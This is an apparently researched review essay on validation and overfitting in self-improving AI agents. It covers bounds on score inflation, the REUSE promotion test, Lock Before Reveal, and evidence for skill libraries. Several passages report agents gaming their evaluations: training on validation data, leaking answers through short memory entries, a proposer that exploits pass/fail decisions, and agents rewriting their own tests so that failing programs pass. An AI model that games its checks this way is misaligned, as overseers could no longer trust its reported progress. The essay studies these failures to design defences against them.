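In the second experiment, the explorers learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, they matched or slightly outperformed explorers that saw scores, as measured on held-out data. Apparently the useful changes were large enough that the exact scores added little.

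One-bit feedback also gives a tighter bound for the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 models and at most seven improvements per run. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49, which gives about 14 million possible histories, or 24 bits. With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the margin between validation and true accuracy is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A version of the bound designed for accuracy scores narrows the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the task and the improvement. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

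These bounds assume that the agents had no prior information about the validation data. The explorers and reproducers were all instances of Claude Opus, whose training data may include old benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and papers about what works on them. The validation and held-out examples often came from the same public test set, so that information could raise both scores and keep the gap between them small. The researchers' own artificial gene-expression data largely avoids this problem, and the reproducers passed on it too.

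### A test that could have failed

If a high validation score depends on details of the validation set, a short prompt should not be able to reproduce it. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set to as few as 200 images or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began training on the validation data.

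Validation performance was more than 10% better than held-out performance at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The researchers then gave reproducers prompts of up to 128 tokens and flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The check therefore had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%. This supports the prediction, but the test was easy. The explorers overfitted by training on validation examples, and the reproducers could not copy this at any prompt length because they did not have the examples. The check also ignores gaps below 5%, and luck in choosing among models scored on 5,000 examples would usually produce smaller gaps than that.

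More importantly for prompt loops, the check cannot detect an instruction that scored well by chance on 16 tasks. The instruction is already short, and a fresh agent given it would probably get a similar score on the same tasks, so only new tasks would show that the score was luck.

### From thousands of examples to tens

The next table shows how the size of the selection set affects three quantities. The first is the margin at the seventh improvement under one-bit feedback, using the basic bound. The second is the score of the best of 50 candidates that answer yes-or-no questions by coin toss, and the third is the score from combining those candidates' votes as candidate 101 did.

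| Examples in the selection set | Margin, points | Best of 50 guessers | Vote of 50 guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | 78% | 92% |
| 64 | 42 | 64% | 76% |
| 256 | 21 | 57% | 64% |
| 5,000 | 4.7 | 52% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 1.5 | 50.5% | 51% |

With 5,000 examples, even the vote gains only 3 points from 50 scores, so the small gaps in the one-bit experiment are weak evidence about whether the strategies were simple. The longer runs with full scores are more informative because the vote would reach 58% after 300 scores. The explorers showed no sign of exploiting their scores in this way.

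With 16 tasks, the bound allows almost any amount of inflation. Inflation occurred in Hu and Tang's loops even though the candidates were short instructions.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of automated searches for model settings. In the rest, the overfitting was usually mild, but sometimes the chosen settings did worse than the defaults.

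*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that compete on Kaggle problems. In earlier work, choosing the agents' final answers by test score instead of validation score had raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that increase must be luck, because the same test scores were used to choose the answers and to judge them. *AIRA2* used one fixed data split, hid the validation labels and chose the final answer on data that the search had not used. Its agent then kept improving, from an average percentile rank of 81.5 at 24 hours to 83.1 at 72 hours. The paper concludes that the earlier problem came from noisy evaluation, including bugs and lucky data splits, and not from memorization. A lucky split can still lead an agent to promote a heuristic that doesn't work.

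### Whether a library is a short description

Each heuristic in a library may be short, but their lengths add up. Arora and Zhang count English as about one bit per character, so a heuristic of 130 characters contains about 130 bits. If the agent shaped every word using a selection set of 5,000 tasks, the margin is about 10 points for one heuristic, 30 for ten and 95 for a hundred. A library of a hundred heuristics is too long to count as a short description under the bound, even though an agent may use only one of them at a time.

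The margin depends only on information from the selection set. If the agent writes its heuristics using other tasks, and uses the selection set only to decide whether to keep each one, 100 decisions contain at most 100 bits. The margin is then about 9 points, however long the heuristics are. It stays the same even if earlier decisions influence later heuristics, provided the agent sees nothing else from the selection set.

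Memory entries that leak answers can be very short. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can in principle encode 16 yes-or-no answers, which is enough for the whole selection set in many of Hu and Tang's runs. Encoding 5,000 answers would take about 300 tokens. An agent can use a stored answer as soon as it reads it, whereas a reproducer has to train a new model.

These margins apply to the library's overall score. If 5,000 tasks are split evenly into a hundred kinds, with one heuristic for each, each heuristic is judged on only 50 tasks. Its success rate has a standard error of up to 7 points, even before any selection bias, so the library's overall gain can be real even if some of its heuristics succeeded only by chance.

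## Guarantees on a reused test set, and testing on new data first

If a proposer learns only which candidates the system promoted, it can fit the selection set only as closely as those decisions allow. Sun and colleagues use this fact in REUSE, a method that tests candidates on one fixed selection set and still limits the chance of even one false promotion in a whole run. REUSE requires withholding scores from the proposer. The agent in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzes each new batch of data with a method it fixed beforehand, and only then learns from the batch, so it needs a steady supply of new data.

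### An error budget for every possible history

REUSE requires a selection set that is a random sample of the tasks the agent will face and that played no part in developing the agent or the proposer. The proposer may study as much other data as it likes. The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. Take any possible history of decisions, such as "no promotion in round 1, candidate 3 in round 2". Together with the proposer's other data and random choices, this history determines the incumbent and the next candidates without any further look at the selection set.
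2. Comparing one of those candidates with the incumbent on the selection set is therefore an ordinary, valid test.
3. The real run follows one of the possible histories. If the chances of error in all the tests under all the histories add up to at most 5%, the real run has at most a 5% chance of containing a false promotion.

Before round t, with p promotions so far and K candidates per round, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had a promotion, and Kᵖ counts the candidates that could have won them. REUSE gives each comparison this error allowance:

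δ = α × w × v / (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹)

Here α is the budget for the whole run, w is 1/(t(t + 1)) and v is 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The values of w sum to 1 over all rounds, as in Wu and colleagues' schedule, and the values of v sum to 1 over all numbers of promotions. The extra factor of K accounts for the candidates in the current round. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2015 that limiting the description length of an analysis can justify reusing a held-out set. REUSE applies the same reasoning to decision histories.

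Suppose the budget is 5%, each round has eight candidates, and the agent is in round 10 after two promotions. There are 36 × 64, or 2,304, possible histories, and each comparison gets 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about 2 in a billion. REUSE uses half of this for a sign test and the other half for a lower bound on the candidate's gain. Like PACE, the sign test uses only the tasks on which the two versions disagree, and it calculates how often a fair coin would give the candidate at least as many wins. The chance of 30 heads in a row is just under 1 in a billion, so the candidate needs at least 30 wins if it has no losses, and more if it has any.

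The next table shows how the requirement grows. The last two columns give the smallest gain, in percentage points, that REUSE can reliably detect if the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks. Both columns use Sun and colleagues' approximation √(2d × ln(2/δ)/n), where d is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree and n is the number of tasks.

| Candidates per round | Round | Earlier promotions | Possible histories | Straight wins needed | Detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
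|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 2,304 | 30 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 200 | 3 | 662 million | 58 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

REUSE is therefore unsuitable for small selection sets. With 16 tasks, as in many of Hu and Tang's runs, and eight candidates per round, it could promote at most one candidate per run, because a second promotion would require at least 17 straight wins.

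Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that exploits the selection set using promotion decisions alone. It gives each candidate a random change with no true effect and a tiny real improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if the random change happens to raise its score on the selection set. After enough promotions, it combines the successful random changes into one candidate with a high score and no true gain. This resembles candidate 101 in the coin-toss example, except that the proposer never sees a score. To stop it, the threshold must rise with the number of promotions about as fast as REUSE's does. The proof covers a class of threshold rules with graded scores, not every pass/fail test. An ordinary proposer probably exploits the decisions far less.

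### Two hundred rounds on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest covering an area from features such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a standard machine learning program. They ran the experiment with 30 seeds on a selection set of 2,000 examples and 30 on a set of 10,000. They counted a promotion as false if it did not raise accuracy on 50,000 held-out examples.

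The table compares REUSE with four of the seven other rules. "Best of eight" greedily accepts the top candidate. "Elite" promotes the same way but edits one of the four best-scoring versions found so far, chosen at random. Final gains are in percentage points on the held-out examples.

| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
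| Best of eight | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 |
| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 |
| 5% split evenly over 1,600 candidates | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 |

Up to 20.7% of promotions were false under the existing rules, while REUSE made no false promotions in sixty runs. That result is consistent with the guarantee, but it could also occur fairly easily if a few percent of runs produced a false promotion in the long run.

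REUSE also searched differently from the other rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. It screened changes on a separate development set of 20,000 examples and tested a draft on the selection set only when the draft had done clearly better on the development set. In ten further runs with 2,000 selection examples, it averaged 4.3 tests and 2.9 promotions per run. When each test has a single candidate, chosen using development data, K is 1 in the formula and only actual tests count as rounds. The fourth test after three promotions then requires 14 straight wins, as in the last row of the earlier table.

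This screening explains how REUSE could promote more candidates than the even split. The even split allowed each of its 1,600 possible candidates an error of 0.003%, while REUSE's first sign test allowed 0.6%. When Sun and colleagues instead tested one candidate on the selection set in every round, promotions fell from 3.2 per run to 1.0 with 2,000 examples, and from 5.9 to 3.3 with 10,000. None of these promotions were false.

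Another experiment isolated the effect of the test on the selection set. The researchers cut the development set to 500 examples and loosened the screening of candidates. Over ten runs with 10,000 selection examples, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that were not true improvements and promoted 47 that were. A version that promoted every submission made six false promotions, the worst of which lowered accuracy by 0.56 points. The final performance of the two versions did not differ significantly.

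### What the guarantee is worth

With 2,000 examples, plain best-of-eight selection made 75 false promotions but still matched REUSE's final performance. False promotions did little lasting damage here because even the worst one lowered performance by only 0.89 points, and later rounds could make up the loss. The selection set overstated best-of-eight's final gain by 0.43 points, so about 94% of the apparent gain was real. It overstated REUSE's gain by 0.05 points (standard errors were about 0.1 for both).

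Four runs that gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points also raised REUSE's average substantially. The other 26 gained 6.5 points on average, and no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44. The draft may explain the exceptional runs, because it could combine several changes before being tested. If so, the other rules could use a draft too, without the guarantee.

The guarantee is more valuable if each promoted version goes straight into use and a bad one could do harm. With 2,000 examples, every version that REUSE promoted was at least 1.2 points better than the one before. If people have to review each change, reviewing a median of 3 promotions per run is much less work than reviewing 13.

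REUSE can also produce a lower bound on the agent's total gain without new data. The better of its two bounds compares the final version directly with the starting one. It averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 examples, when the true gain was 7.0, and 5.3 points with 10,000, when the true gain was 7.2. It never exceeded the true gain in any of the 60 runs. But an audit on 2,000 unused examples would be more informative. If the starting and final versions disagreed on 15% of them, an ordinary 95% lower bound would be about 1.4 points below the measured gain.

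Covertype is a single task with tabular data, on which scoring a candidate takes almost no compute. Each run scores up to 1,600 candidates on 20,000 development examples, for a total of up to 32 million predictions, and few developers could afford that many attempts by a language model agent. Wang and colleagues show one way to reduce the scoring needed, with a batch test that stops early and can use scores from earlier rounds to predict the current ones. In six recorded runs of a model rewriting its own prompt, the test decided each round using an average of 19.4% of the scores, with no wrong decisions. It also shares one error budget across all rounds, but unlike REUSE's guarantee, its guarantee does not extend to new tasks.

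### Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

The agent in He and colleagues' paper analyzes randomized experiments, such as a company's test of a new feature on a random half of its users. Users differ so much that the feature's effect is hard to see. An analyst can reduce this noise by predicting each user's outcome from past behavior. The agent's heuristics are small programs that compute useful predictors, such as the number of orders a user placed in the last 90 days.

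The analysis gives each user a score, which starts as the predicted outcome with the feature minus the predicted outcome without it. If the user got the feature, the analysis adds twice the prediction error (the actual outcome minus the predicted one), and otherwise it subtracts it. Suppose a user would spend $12 with the feature and $10 without it, but the model predicts $9 and $8. With the feature, the score is (9 − 8) + 2 × (12 − 9), or 7. Without it, the score is (9 − 8) − 2 × (10 − 8), or −3. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected score is 2, which is the true effect even though the predictions were poor. With perfect predictions, the score would be 2 in both cases, so better programs make the estimate more precise without biasing it.

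This works only if the choice of program does not depend on the results of the experiment. An agent that tries many programs on a finished experiment can pick one whose errors happen to make the feature look effective. He and colleagues prevent this with a rule called Lock Before Reveal, which the system applies to each batch of users:

1. Fix the current programs and the new candidates, and fit all the prediction models on earlier data.
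2. Reveal the batch's outcomes and score its users with the current programs. These scores are final.
3. Use the same outcomes to check which candidates would have improved the predictions, and add those to the programs for the next batch.

The final estimate averages the scores from all batches, so every outcome counts as evidence. Each outcome also helps the agent improve, but it cannot influence its own analysis.

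To measure false positives, He and colleagues ran experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Eleven language models each analyzed 240 of these experiments, with ten rounds to improve their programs. When the models searched on the complete data, 11.1% of the reported results were statistically significant, instead of the nominal 5%. The rate was 6.8% under Lock Before Reveal and 7.5% for the models' first programs, which they wrote before seeing any outcomes. Ten unrelated analyses would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The 11.1% rate is close to what two unrelated analyses would give, probably because each model's programs overlapped heavily from round to round.

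Lock Before Reveal removed the errors due to searching, but its error rate was still 6.8%, above the 5% target. Chance in the random assignments may explain this. If all the models analyzed the same 240 assignments and the true rate was 5%, the observed rate would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so 6.8% would be unremarkable. In a separate check with 2,000 new assignments and a real effect, the 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time.

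The order of events mattered more than the programs. When the researchers reanalyzed the complete data with each program proposed under Lock Before Reveal and reported the most significant result, the false-positive rate rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1% depending on the model.

In experiments with a real effect, the agent's confidence intervals were on average 15% narrower than with no adjustment, equivalent to having about 40% more users. Most of this came from the first program, which narrowed the intervals by 11% before the agent had learned from any outcome. The usual safe alternative is to search on some of the data and estimate the effect from the rest. With three of the ten batches set aside for searching, the intervals were 3.5% wider than with no adjustment, because losing 30% of the data widens an interval by about 20%, more than the adjustment narrowed it.

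The guarantee covers the estimated effect, not the programs. The method greedily adds a candidate to the pool if it lowers prediction error on one new batch by any amount. With GPT-5.6 Luna, admitting every candidate gave slightly narrower intervals than this rule did, though the final pool contained 179 features instead of 95. Useless programs did little harm in this setting, but an agent whose heuristics can break something would need a stricter rule.

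Lock Before Reveal is similar to preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before collecting data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration protects against selective analysis only if the data do not yet exist. The data used by He and colleagues already existed, and their software withheld the outcomes from the agent until the reveal. An agent that could open the files could defeat the rule, just as a proposer that could read the selection set's scores would invalidate REUSE. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that if a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, its scores may rise because they measure something different.

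### Withheld feedback or new data

An agent could also test its heuristics on new tasks in every round. Candidates would then be independent of the tasks used to test them, and the error budget would not have to cover possible histories. In the worked example, the allowance in round 10 would be 0.05/(110 × 8), or about 6 in 100,000 instead of 2 in a billion. If half of that went to the sign test, 16 straight wins would be enough instead of 30.

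Testing on new data takes more tasks over many rounds, however. To detect a gain of 2 points when the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, the agent would need about 5,000 new tasks each round, or about 100,000 over 20 rounds. REUSE would need about 10,000, but it could use them again in the next round. An agent could need fewer new tasks if it screened candidates on other data and tested only a few, as REUSE did on Covertype.

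REUSE's main drawback is that the proposer cannot learn from failures on the selection set. This may not matter much when improvements are large, since Bertran and colleagues' agents did as well with one-bit feedback as with full scores. But a proposer that rewrites prompts by reading failed attempts needs a separate supply of development tasks. Testing on new data removes that need, because the agent can study every failure in a batch after the test. Sun and colleagues suggest periodically refreshing the selection set, which would combine the two approaches, but their current guarantee does not cover this.

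Companies with many users have the steadiest supply of new data. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a deployed agent that writes strategies for a recommendation system, tests them on live users and uses the results to write better ones. Each strategy is tested on new user behavior, which prevents adaptive reuse, but picking the best of many strategies would still favor lucky ones. Live tests also expose users to bad strategies, so human experts check each strategy for system-level risks before it goes live.

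Agents that work through a stream of tasks can also test on new data first, without running formal experiments. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) scores an agent's first attempts at each task before the agent learns from them, which statisticians call prequential evaluation. The average score is a fair measure of the agent's performance as it changed, but it does not show which heuristics helped.

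In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply prequential testing to individual heuristics. Their system, StepLearn, writes rules that each predict an observable effect of an action. The agent can use a new rule immediately, but StepLearn keeps it for later episodes only if its predictions come true in enough episodes other than the ones that produced it. With GPT-5-mini, StepLearn succeeded on 59.9% of web tasks and 84.0% of simulated household tasks, compared with 55.6% and 71.3% for the strongest alternative. These gains include the benefit of using new rules immediately, so they do not show how much the validation contributed.

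StepLearn's validation also has no set error rate. If two correct predictions and no wrong ones were enough to pass, a rule whose prediction came true half the time would pass a quarter of the time. Some later episodes may repeat the task that produced the rule, and those are weaker evidence than new tasks. The system hides each rule from the agent during validation, so a correct prediction shows that the rule describes the environment accurately, but not that following it leads to more successes.

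## Skill libraries: how much a skill's success record proves

StepLearn keeps a rule if the rule's predictions come true. Most skill libraries instead evaluate skills by task outcomes, but they differ in how much evidence they require and who judges it. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) pioneered such libraries with an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to draw general insights from an agent's past attempts. Two systems from 2026 are stricter. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) scores each new skill on validation questions before keeping it, and *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) retires skills that do badly in use.

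| System | What gets a skill in | Who judges | Evidence at that point | What removes a skill | Record of rejected skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | The program completes its task | A second copy of GPT-4 | One success | Nothing | None mentioned |
| ExpeL | GPT-4 proposes an insight after reading past attempts | GPT-4 (the benchmark judges the attempts) | No uses | Its vote count reaches zero | None mentioned |
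| EvoSkill | The agent outscores the weakest version in a pool | The benchmark's answers | One run through the validation set | Better-scoring versions push it out | Every proposal, with its score |
| Ratchet | At least three failures share a pattern | The benchmark's tests, with a model labelling the failures | No uses | A poor record over 100 or more uses, or a full library | Retired skills and all their results |

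### Entry on one success, or none

In Voyager, GPT-4 writes a program for a task such as crafting a stone shovel and has up to four rounds to get it right. As soon as a second copy of GPT-4 judges the task complete, Voyager adds the program to its library. One success is fairly good evidence here, because a program that has produced a stone shovel will probably do so again if the agent has the materials. The judge makes mistakes, such as failing to recognize spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

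Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as other agents. Removing the judge cut the number of items by 73%. But the judge also gives advice and decides when the agent moves on to a new task, so this figure does not measure how well the judge filters skills. The library as a whole helped the agent in a new world, where it needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds for each of four unfamiliar tasks with the library, and 26 to 36 without it.

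ExpeL first collects attempts at training tasks, then shows GPT-4 either a failed and a successful attempt at one task or a list of successes. GPT-4 can add an insight, which starts with a count of two, and can later vote to raise or lower that count by one. The counts reflect only GPT-4's opinions, so they are not a track record. The agent made all the attempts before any insight existed, so ExpeL adopts every insight untried.

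On new HotpotQA questions, the agent answered 39% correctly with ExpeL and 28% without it. With ExpeL's insights but not its examples of past successes, it scored 36%. The list of insights therefore helped, but no experiment tested the voting or any single insight.

### Seventeen validation questions

EvoSkill keeps a small pool of agent versions, each with its own skills. A model analyzes one version's failures on training questions and proposes a new skill or an edit to an existing one. The changed version enters the pool if there is room or if it outscores the weakest member on the validation set.

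For OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, the validation set had only 17 questions. Suppose the pool is full, the weakest skill in it got 10 right, and the agent's true accuracy is 60%. A new skill that makes no difference then has a 45% chance of entering the pool, if its score is independent of earlier scores. A skill that raises accuracy to 70% has a 78% chance.

Accuracy on the test questions rose from 60.6% to between 63.4% and 65.8% in three runs with different amounts of training data. It reached 67.9% when Alzubi and colleagues merged the skills from separate runs. Each setting was run only once, and with about 200 test questions, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 3 points if they disagree on a fifth of the questions. The gain on a second benchmark, SealQA, was larger (12.1 points), but that test had fewer than 100 questions.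 No experiment ran the loop without the validation step, so the step's contribution is unknown.

### Retirement after 100 uses

Ratchet writes a skill when several failures look alike, and the agent can use at most one skill per task. A skill's score is its successes minus its failures, divided by its uses. Ratchet retires a skill if this score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 uses, which means a success rate of 45% or less. The library holds up to 50 active skills, and once it is full, each new skill replaces the one with the lowest score.

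Zhang and colleagues ran Ratchet for 100 rounds on difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 26% of these tasks without skills. The table shows the change in success rate on 40 held-out tasks from the first ten rounds to the last ten, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Change, points |
|---|---|
| Standard | +32.8 |
| Room for 100 active skills | +31.7 |
| No guide to writing skills | +18.7 |
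| Text search picks the skill instead of the model | +7.7 |
| No skills | +0.2 |
| Retirement after 20 uses at a success rate of 50% or less | −1.9 |

The library's overall benefit is far too large to be luck. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that retiring skills is essential, but they tested no version without it. The last row shows only that retiring skills too readily does harm.

Their retirement score also ignores how often the agent succeeds without the skill. On these tasks, a skill that raised success from 26% to 40% would score −0.20 and be retired after 100 uses. On a second benchmark, of software bugs, the agent solved 65% without skills, so a skill that lowered success to 50% would score zero and be kept. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far bad skills can lower performance, but the proof assumes that the score measures the gain over using no skill. Even if it did, the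 limit is 35 points below the no-skill level, so it guarantees nothing when that level is only 26%.

Ratchet probably removed many skills while their records were still short. In a typical run, it wrote about 152 skills and retired 89. The agent made about 10,000 attempts and used a skill on roughly 73% of held-out tasks. If it used skills at the same rate on training tasks, at most 73 skills could have reached 100 uses. The others must have been removed because the library was full, which can happen after any number of uses. However, doubling the library's size did not raise the average gain, so these early removals may have done little harm.

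For the software bugs, Zhang and colleagues report only the best of 20 rounds, which averaged 87%. With 60 held-out tasks, the best of 20 rounds could score as much as 11 points above the average by luck, so up to half of the 22-point gain may be luck.

*Skill-V* (2026) has more direct evidence that filtering helps. Success rose from 75.0% to 95.3% when changes to the library had to pass validation. But the underlying model was trained alongside the library, so the filter also affected the training. With the trained model fixed, the final library did only 6.3 points better than the initial one.

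Skills that nobody has checked can make an agent worse. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with none, while curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points. On the same benchmark, however, *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that self-written skills lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.6 points but raised GPT-5.2's by 7.2. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, concludes that the main obstacle is now checking skills before they enter a library, rather than writing them.

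### Why a skill's record is weaker than a backtest

A five-year backtest contains about 1,250 daily returns per strategy. By comparison, skills in Ratchet average about 48 uses each (roughly 7,300 uses across 152 skills), so a typical success rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

The agent also chooses when to use a skill, and the tasks it chooses may be unusually easy or hard. *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0* describes an agent that, without skills, solved 52 of 89 command-line tasks in all five runs and never solved 16 others. In one experiment, the agent chose to read a skill on about a third of the tasks. A skill that it read only on the 52 easy tasks would have a perfect record even if it did nothing. A skill's record should be compared with the agent's success on the same tasks without the skill, which an ordinary usage log does not include.

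Even comparing results with and without a skill can mislead, because adding any text to a prompt may change the result. *SkillCenter* (2026) controlled for this with a placebo of irrelevant skills of the same length. Skills found by keyword never outperformed the placebo. A skill chosen because the task required it made a decisive difference, but only when the model lacked the knowledge in it.

Several skills can also share the credit for one success. ExpeL puts its full list of insights into every prompt, and Voyager retrieves five skills at a time. If five skills always appear together and one of them raises success from 60% to 80%, all five will have records of 80%. Someone would have to remove them one at a time to find out which one works. Ratchet avoids this by using at most one skill per task.

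Voyager's tasks get harder as the agent progresses, so an early skill may have a better record than a later one because its tasks were easier. Changing the model can also skew the comparison. In the Terminal-Bench experiments, replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 raised the success rate without skills from 60.2% to 65.9%. If a library kept its old records through such a change, recently used skills would look better than they are.

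### Checks that agents write themselves

These records prove even less if the agent decides what counts as success. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs to play five Atari video games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both its program and the tests for it. The researchers then measured the final programs' real scores in games the models could not see.

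In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, yet 15 of the 35 programs did worse than random play in the hidden games. Some of the gap may arise because the hidden games, unlike the tests, could repeat an action unexpectedly. Two restrictions on the tests did not fix the problem. One prevented the model from visibly weakening its tests, and the other required its program to beat a trivial opponent. With each restriction, four of six models did worse on Breakout than with no restriction.

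Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any rule for accepting or rejecting changes that uses only evidence the agent can see. The probability of rejecting a harmless change plus the probability of accepting a harmful one is at least 1 − TV, where TV (total variation distance) is the largest difference between harmless and harmful changes in the probability of any visible result. Suppose the agent sees only whether a change passes its tests, and harmless changes pass 98% of the time and harmful ones 95%. TV is then 0.03, so the two error rates must add up to at least 97%.

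Their remedy, SEAL, compares the old and new programs on hidden games and rejects the new one if it does clearly worse. The agent learns only whether the new program was rejected. On Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score with all six models tested, for example from 7.9 to 30.0 with Gemini-3-Flash, although results varied widely between runs. Showing the agent the scores from the hidden games never helped, and it lowered the average with five of the six models.

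A smaller experiment gave every method the same number of proposals. The final score averaged 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the system used the agent's own tests but restored the previous version after a failure, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the improvement in that experiment therefore came from restoring the previous version, and the outside audit added little.

An outside audit can also approve a worse program by chance. In one run, SEAL accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later candidates.

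Tests written by a separate model can still be unreliable. In OpenSkill, a second model writes tests from documentation and other public sources, without seeing the real tests. Yan and colleagues compared the two sets of tests on 84 attempts. Overall, 49% of the attempts passed the real tests. Of the attempts that passed the model's tests, 57% also passed the real ones, compared with 31% of those that failed the model's tests.

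Such a noisy judge hides most of a skill's effect. Attempts that really succeeded passed the model's tests 80% of the time, but so did 58% of those that failed. If a skill raised true success from 50% to 70%, the pass rate would rise only from 69% to 74%. Detecting that increase would take more than 15 times as many uses as with a perfect judge. Repeated revision against these tests may also have caused overfitting, since performance on a social reasoning benchmark fell from 82.7% with up to three rounds of revision to 78.0% with up to ten.

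Self-written tests can also leave out requirements that the task description does not mention. *Veritas* (2026) gives the example of a refund for which company policy requires the agent to get confirmation beforehand and report back afterwards. A test based only on the task description would pass an agent that skipped both steps.

### Good skills with an unlucky start

The opposite error is to drop a good skill because its first few uses went badly. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit on any stove lid, even a cold one.

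An agent that overrates a skill keeps using it, and later results correct the mistake, but an agent that underrates a skill stops using it and gets no new results. Suppose a skill succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 60% without it, and the agent drops any skill with fewer than three successes in its first five uses. The agent will drop this good skill 16% of the time and never discover the mistake. It will also keep 68% of useless skills, those that succeed only 60% of the time.

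Ratchet gained nothing when it retired skills after 20 uses, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unlucky starts. A skill with a true success rate of 60% would indeed have a 24% chance of failing the first check, and it would face more checks in later rounds. But this version also raised the required success rate from 45% to 50%. A skill that improved success from 26% to 45% would fail the first check 75% of the time, mostly because the standard was too high for such hard tasks.

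EvoSkill's log of rejected proposals could have a similar effect. The model that writes new proposals is given the earlier failures and has to explain how any similar idea differs from them. In the example with 17 questions, a skill that raised accuracy from 60% to 70% had a 22% chance of rejection, and the log would then count against the idea in later rounds. Recording the number of questions behind each score would make such a rejection easier to discount.

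Ratchet keeps the results of retired skills so that it can reinstate them. An agent could also retry dropped skills on a few randomly chosen tasks, though it would need more tasks as the number of dropped skills grew. If it set aside 5% of 1,000 tasks for 100 dropped skills, each would get only half a retry on average. The agent should probably retry the skills with the shortest records first, since those records are the weakest evidence of how well a skill works.

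### A worked ledger

The numbers in the following ledger are invented for illustration. An agent has tried 200 skills 25 times each and recorded every result. Without a skill, it succeeds on 60% of the same tasks.

Each success rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or 9.8 percentage points. If all the skills are useless, the luckiest should have a success rate of about 60 + 2.75 × 9.8, or 87% (the exact binomial figure is 85%). If one skill has succeeded 21 of 25 times, or 84%, its p-value when tested alone is 0.0095, but about two of 200 useless skills would do at least as well.

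| Successes in 25 uses | Chance for one useless skill | Expected number among 200 useless skills | Chance for a skill with a true rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 2.9% | 5.9 | 62% |
| 21 or more | 0.95% | 1.9 | 42% |
| 22 or more | 0.24% | 0.5 | 23% |
| 23 or more | 0.04% | 0.09 | 10% |
| 24 or more | 0.005% | 0.01 | 3% |

Under each of the corrections from finance, this skill's record alone is not enough to justify promoting it. Bonferroni's correction would require 24 successes to keep the chance of any false promotion below 5%, and a skill with a true rate of 80% would get that many only 3% of the time. The skill's deflated score is below 0.5 because its 84% success rate is lower than the 87% that luck alone would give the best of 200. If true success rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, shrinkage puts this skill's true rate at about 65%.

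The records of the other skills in the ledger matter too. If six skills had 21 or more successes, luck would explain only about two of them. Most of the six would probably be useful, but the ledger could not show which ones.

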